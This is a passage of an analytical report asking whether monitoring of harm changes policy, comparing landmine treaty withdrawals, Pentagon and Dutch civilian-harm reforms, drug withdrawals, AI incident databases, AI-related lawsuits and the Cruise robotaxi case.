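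Clearing land depends much more on money and peace than on monitoring. Between 1999 and the end of 2025, 31 member countries finished clearing their land, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Civilian Landmine Casualties Escalate* (2025), and Croatia became the 32nd in March 2026. Members had set a goal of a mine-free world by 2025 and missed it by a wide margin. Teams still cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). The Monitor can show donors where the mines are, but the donors decide whether to pay, as the American aid cuts of 2025 showed.

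Insiders wrote most of the accounts that credit the Monitor with changing policy. Human Rights Watch helps to produce the Monitor, and Wareham, who wrote the longest study of its impact, *What if No One's Watching* (2006), had coordinated its research for six years. The insiders' examples of governments that cut the stocks of mines they keep for training are specific enough to check, which makes them more convincing than the general claim that scrutiny produced compliance.

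### Five governments leave the treaty

In 2025 five members gave notice that they were leaving, and each exit took effect six months later. Human Rights Watch (2025) gives the dates of the notices.

| Country | Gave notice | Left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

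All five withdrawing countries cited the threat from Russia. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members, and that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines. Lebanon joined the treaty after the five gave notice, and 162 countries remain members.

Ukraine is one of the 162, but it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty until the end of its war with Russia. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal, so Ukraine is still legally bound. The other members formally rejected the suspension at their meeting that December, which Ukraine did not attend. ABC News reports that the Monitor's 2026 edition found Ukraine had been using antipersonnel mines.

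At least 22 member governments expressed deep concern about the withdrawals, as did the UN secretary-general, the International Committee of the Red Cross and more than 100 Nobel laureates. At least 80,000 people signed a petition in protest. At the December meeting, members agreed on the word "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

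The United States, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, also loosened its policy. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed the restrictions of 2022 by ordering a new policy that would let American commanders use antipersonnel mines anywhere in the world if the mines deactivate themselves.

### Why the casualty figures did not stop them

The five governments could leave the treaty without disputing the Monitor's figures. According to Counter-IED Report, Finland said it remained committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims and had based its decision on its defence needs. The Monitor counts the people mines hurt but does not measure a minefield's military value to an outnumbered army, which a defence ministry was bound to consider as well.

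The casualties were also easier to dismiss because of where they happened. Half of those recorded in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which ever joined the treaty. A Finnish or Polish officer could argue that the harm came from armies and militias that laid mines without maps or fences, and that a disciplined force would do better. Mark Hiznay, the Monitor's editor for ban policy, answered that clearing mined land can take decades and that people go on getting hurt long after the fighting stops. He was right about past wars, but he was asking governments to give more weight to a future danger to civilians than to a possible invasion.

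Some of the Monitor's evidence even helped the case against the mine ban. The Monitor had documented Russia's extensive use of mines in Ukraine, and Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) quotes Ukraine's foreign ministry as arguing that this gave an "asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". By showing that Russia was laying mines freely, the Monitor strengthened the argument that only Russia's neighbours were holding back.

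A diplomat told Human Rights Watch that the treaty's negotiators had wanted a breach to be so politically damaging that no government would risk one. The five governments avoided a breach by withdrawing openly, with six months' notice and without needing anyone's consent. The Monitor could embarrass a member that kept too many mines, because that government had promised to keep few. It had much less influence over governments that publicly took back the promise with the support of voters who feared Russia.

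The Monitor will also know less about these countries. Former members do not have to submit yearly reports on their mines, so the official figures will stop just as three of the five start production.

### The Pentagon's plan for civilian harm

On 25 August 2022 the US Department of Defense published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions. The department promised trained staff in each command, a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and its first department-wide database of civilian harm.

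Monitors had wanted something like the Pentagon's 2022 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan for years. Human Rights Watch (2022) points out that non-governmental organisations had documented the underlying problems for more than two decades. The immediate pressure came from journalism about particular strikes. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Commanders first defended the strike, and the Pentagon admitted its mistake only after reporters had traced the victims. In *US civilian harm policy*, PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, also credits coverage of a 2019 strike at Baghuz in Syria. Airwars' *United States new Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan cautiously welcomed* (2022) describes years of pressure by many groups, with a prize-winning series in *The New York Times* as the catalyst.

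Officials also had their own evidence. The plan built on nine studies from 2013 to 2022 by the RAND Corporation and branches of the armed forces (Department of Defense Inspector General, 2026). Airwars' estimates probably helped to convince people that Kabul was not a freak accident, but officials had these other sources, so nobody can isolate the estimates' effect. The plan also ignored Airwars' work on past victims. It did not reopen any of the 2,674 claims of harm that the coalition against Islamic State had rejected, or mention 37 claims that were still unanswered.

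When the plan came out, Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch warned that the Pentagon needed to hire the staff before the next change of leadership. By February 2025 officials had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four. The inspector general found that officials had also wasted time. Fifteen parts of the department had struggled to recruit, and the steering committee did not decide which office was responsible for each action until December 2024.

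In March 2025, however, staff learned that the policy office and the centre would both close, as Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*. Funding stopped for the database, which was due to start operating that October, and the steering committee stopped meeting. The centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026), which also reports that the Pentagon is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

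The law has not prevented this. Congress had required the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and, later, to run the centre. According to Army Times (2026), the department asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the requirement for the centre. At a hearing a year later, a lawmaker told officials that they were already breaking the law. The inspector general recommended a plan for complying with the law, but the Pentagon's policy chief replied that he saw no need for one.

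During the Iran war of 2026, the senior American commander dismissed reports of civilian deaths and said that the military had no means of checking reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) noted that the abandoned database could have helped the military check them. A former head of assessments at the centre called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that understated the damage.

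### The Hawija strike

On the night of 2 June 2015, a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State car bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The explosives inside detonated, flattening much of the surrounding district and killing more than 80 civilians. The Dutch defence ministry heard within weeks that civilians had probably died, but the minister told parliament that she knew of no civilian deaths from Dutch strikes.

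Airwars had recorded the deaths in Hawija but could not identify which country's aircraft had dropped the bomb. Reporters at the Dutch broadcaster NOS and the newspaper *NRC* traced it to the Netherlands, and the Dutch government admitted responsibility in November 2019. Defence minister Ank Bijleveld narrowly survived a vote of no confidence. The Netherlands spent more than €4 million on rebuilding projects in Hawija but did not offer victims individual compensation. In January 2025, an independent commission reported that the ministry had not informed parliament properly.

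The admission led to lasting changes. Airwars (2025) traces a series of Dutch reforms to this strike, including a ministry team that works on protecting civilians. In late 2024 the ministry opened a channel through which anyone can report harm from Dutch operations. *Tracking Civilian Harm from the Use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (Karlshoej-Pedersen, 2025) describes how Airwars helped the team build its methods for tracking harm over a year, and how Dutch researchers investigating a strike visited the site and interviewed survivors. The ministry now publishes the progress and outcome of every investigation.

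Britain and the Netherlands fought Islamic State in the same coalition, and Airwars monitored and lobbied both governments. Britain dropped far more bombs but still admits to only one civilian death, and in 2025 Airwars and PAX ranked it below the Netherlands and the United States on protecting civilians. Dutch ministers faced proof that a Dutch aircraft had caused a particular disaster and that parliament had been told otherwise. No reporter has yet confronted British ministers with comparable evidence.

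### The declaration on explosive weapons

In November 2022 governments adopted a political declaration on bombing and shelling in towns, and nearly 90 have endorsed it. Counts of harm contributed more clearly to this declaration than to the American or Dutch reforms. Action on Armed Violence, a British charity that counts casualties from English-language news reports, had found year after year that about nine in ten people hurt by explosive weapons in populated areas were civilians. UN officials and campaigners often quoted that figure.

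The declaration also recognises the value of recording civilian casualties, and signatories commit to collecting and publishing data on the harm. But this commitment applies only "where feasible and appropriate", and nobody can enforce it. Russia and Israel have not endorsed the declaration.

The declaration seems to have had little effect so far. At a military workshop that Airwars and the British group Article 36 held in November 2023, several participants said their governments had signed it believing they already complied. Karlshoej-Pedersen, who reports this, concludes that the declaration had brought few marked improvements and that no country with an active military fully lives up to it. Officials had cited the data and signed the declaration in response, but mostly did not change what their armies did.

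According to the same paper, outsiders' reports prompted more than 70 per cent of the coalition's investigations into civilian harm in the war against Islamic State, which is a more concrete sign of influence. But the coalition rejected almost all the claims on which it had questioned Airwars, so the reports were much more effective at starting investigations than at changing their conclusions.

### What led regulators to withdraw 462 medicines

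Drug monitoring is credited with more decisions than landmine or airstrike monitoring. In *Post-marketing Withdrawal of 462 Medicinal Products Because of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched the world's literature for medicines that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn for safety reasons between 1953 and 2013. For each, they identified the first report of the reaction, the date of the first withdrawal and the best evidence behind the decision.

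In 72 per cent of withdrawals, the evidence was individual case reports, with no trial or comparison group. Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal. The median delay between the first report of harm and the first withdrawal was six years, and had not consistently shortened over the decades. In a related 2015 study, the same three researchers examined 95 medicines withdrawn because of deaths. In 47 per cent of those cases, the withdrawal came more than two years after the first report of a death.

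Some of that time was unavoidable, because a single report rarely justifies withdrawing a useful medicine. The study also covers only medicines that were withdrawn. It cannot show how often regulators ignored reports that deserved action, or how often they withdrew a harmless medicine.

The differences between countries are harder to excuse. Only 43 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country, and withdrawals were least likely in Africa. Regulators can read the same medical journals, so much of this variation must come from differences in their staff, powers and willingness to act.

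Withdrawing a drug is also the rarest response. A study of the FDA's 2010 safety label changes (Lester and colleagues, 2013) found that about half of them came from spontaneous reports. The FDA cites these reports in its own documents as the reason for the new warning, so the whole path from report to policy change can be traced.

The influence of outside critics is harder to establish. In 1978 and again in 2006, Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to ban the painkiller propoxyphene. The drug left the American market in 2010, after a new study showed that ordinary doses could disturb the heart's rhythm. The group also petitioned against the diabetes drug troglitazone in 1998, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2000. In both cases British authorities or companies acted before the FDA did, and the FDA acted after further evidence. Public Citizen may have hastened the decisions, or it may have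 picked drugs that were already in trouble. To find out, researchers would need to compare the drugs in all its petitions, including the failed ones, with drugs that had similar reports but no petition.

### Where the AI trackers' data has gone

The AI trackers have most clearly influenced the forms that officials use. McGregor writes that the AIID helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, and that this framework prompted work on incident standards at ETSI and ISO, two international standards bodies. The OECD's 2025 framework supports the main part of his claim, since it names the AIID as one of its sources, alongside AIM and the OECD's own portal on product recalls. The framework has 29 fields for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 is meant to be consistent with the OECD's work.

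This influence is real, but it affects what officials will ask about an incident and owes little to what the trackers have found. The OECD would have needed a list of fields anyway, and without the AIID it would probably have relied more on product recalls.

American officials have noticed the trackers but have not relied on them. In 2024 the standards institute NIST wrote in its guidance on generative AI that there were no formal channels for reporting AI incidents. It mentioned the public databases as a partial substitute and warned that their maintainers choose cases ad hoc, sometimes by the amount of media coverage.

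Researchers and journalists do cite incident trackers. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported 233 incidents in the AIID for 2024, up 56 per cent in a year, and *The Guardian* drew on the AIID's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale. Those who cite the total tend to omit the editors' warning that it does not measure how dangerous AI has become.

When Bommasani and colleagues recommended that California adopt adverse event reporting, they drew mainly on lessons from the early internet, consumer products and energy. They argued that no safety policy can prevent every harm, an argument that would hold even if no incident tracker existed. California's incident law and the bills in Congress are easier to trace to that kind of reasoning, and to fear of catastrophe, than to any count of past incidents. McGregor's own list of the AIID's achievements includes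 no law and no company that changed a product because of it, though he would have every reason to mention one if he knew of it.

### Changes that followed lawsuits and the press

Companies, police and legislators have changed their behaviour over AI several times, and the changes usually began with a family, a reporter or a court.

| Change | What came before it |
| --- | --- |
| Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone (2024) | The settlement of a suit by Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested |
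| The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent (May 2025) | Campaigning by teenage girls whose classmates had made such images |
| OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT (September 2025) | The Raine family's lawsuit, a month earlier |
| California requires companion chatbots to have safeguards against suicide (October 2025) | Lawsuits and campaigning by bereaved parents |
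| Character.AI stops open-ended chats for under-18s (November 2025) | Several families' lawsuits and pressure from officials |
| American cities cancel contracts for Flock's licence plate readers | Records requests and newspaper investigations |

The order of events does not prove that one caused another, and OpenAI may already have been working on parental controls. The causal link is clearest in Detroit, where the new rules were terms of the settlement. The rules also bar police from putting someone in a line-up based only on a facial recognition match, as they had done with Porcha Woodruff.

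The AIID has records of many of these cases, but its editors compiled them from the same court filings and news reports that had already reached the legislators. This limits how much a news-based tracker can affect policy through any single famous case. It could have more effect with obscure cases, by showing a state legislature that the wrongful arrest it is considering is the tenth of its kind.

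California's chatbot law may also improve the data. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, a number no public body has had before. The requirement exists because parents campaigned.

### Who had the power and duty to act

Robotaxis are one part of the AI industry that already has regulators with real powers. In October 2023 another car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first compulsory reports to the national road-safety regulator left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within about three weeks of the crash, the national regulator later fined the company $1.5 million for the omission, and General Motors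 stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise had to respond because regulators could take its cars off the road. By contrast, only 48 incidents in the AIID had a recorded response by 2025.

| Field | Who could act on the data | Duty to act | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs | Regulators that can restrict or ban a product | Yes, in law | Many warnings and withdrawals, often years late |
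| Robotaxis | State and national regulators | Yes, in law | Cruise lost its permits within weeks |
| Landmines | Treaty members, who can question one another but not punish | Shared, through yearly meetings | Smaller training stocks, but no hold on those who left |
| American airstrikes | The Pentagon itself | Yes, in law since 2018 | Reforms, then most of them undone |
| Dutch airstrikes | The ministry, under pressure from parliament | Political | Reforms that have lasted so far |
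| Explosive weapons | Each government for itself | Political promise only | Few changes in practice |
| Most AI harm in the trackers | Usually nobody in particular | None | Mainly shared definitions |

Monitoring has generally changed policy more where monitors had formal power, but the American military is an exception. Its monitoring was backed by a legal duty, a budget and a centre that Congress had written into law, yet these safeguards failed within a few months. The FDA and the road-safety regulators police other organisations, and a drug company cannot dismiss the FDA's safety staff. The Pentagon was policing itself. A defence secretary can remove the people who count his department's mistakes, and only Congress or the courts can make him reinstate them.

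This suggests that a regulator could oversee a private company that sells an AI system much as the FDA oversees a drug manufacturer. When a police force or a benefits office uses the system, however, the government would be judging itself, so people would need a parliament, a court or an independent inspector to insist on an answer. Robodebt ended only when a legal challenge forced the government to answer.

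### Campaigns and political will

A simpler explanation for much of this record is that campaigns and political will change policy and counting harm matters little. The best evidence for this comes from landmines. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in fourteen months and sign a ban, and 122 did so before anyone had a worldwide count of casualties. The 2025 withdrawals from the treaty came while the Monitor's figures were rising. The Pentagon's case is similar, since the evidence on civilian deaths was much the same in 2025 as in 2022 and only the leadership had changed. Even drug regulators reached different decisions in different countries from the same reports.

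Single cases have also moved governments more than totals have. Dutch ministers had to answer for the 2015 airstrike on Hawija, and American officials for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, after years in which Airwars' much larger estimates of civilian deaths had led to little government response. This suggests that a bigger database of AI incidents may not lead to regulation by itself.

Political pressure does not explain every policy change. Monitoring found the RotaShield cases, and no campaign was demanding the vaccine's withdrawal. Chile was under no general pressure over landmines in 2003, when it was already destroying its stockpile ahead of schedule, but it cut its training stock after critics had a specific number to object to. Campaigners also rely on records. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines built Landmine Monitor because it expected to need evidence once governments stopped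 paying attention, so the campaign and the monitoring cannot be treated as separate influences.

Some official practices have also continued after political support for them weakened. This year, with the Pentagon's centre reduced to a handful of people, the US military still accepted that two of its strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. Congress has for some years required a yearly report on civilian casualties from American operations, which may explain the admission better than any remaining enthusiasm for the 2022 plan. Airwars had already recorded both strikes, but nobody outside the military knows how much weight its reviewers gave to those records.
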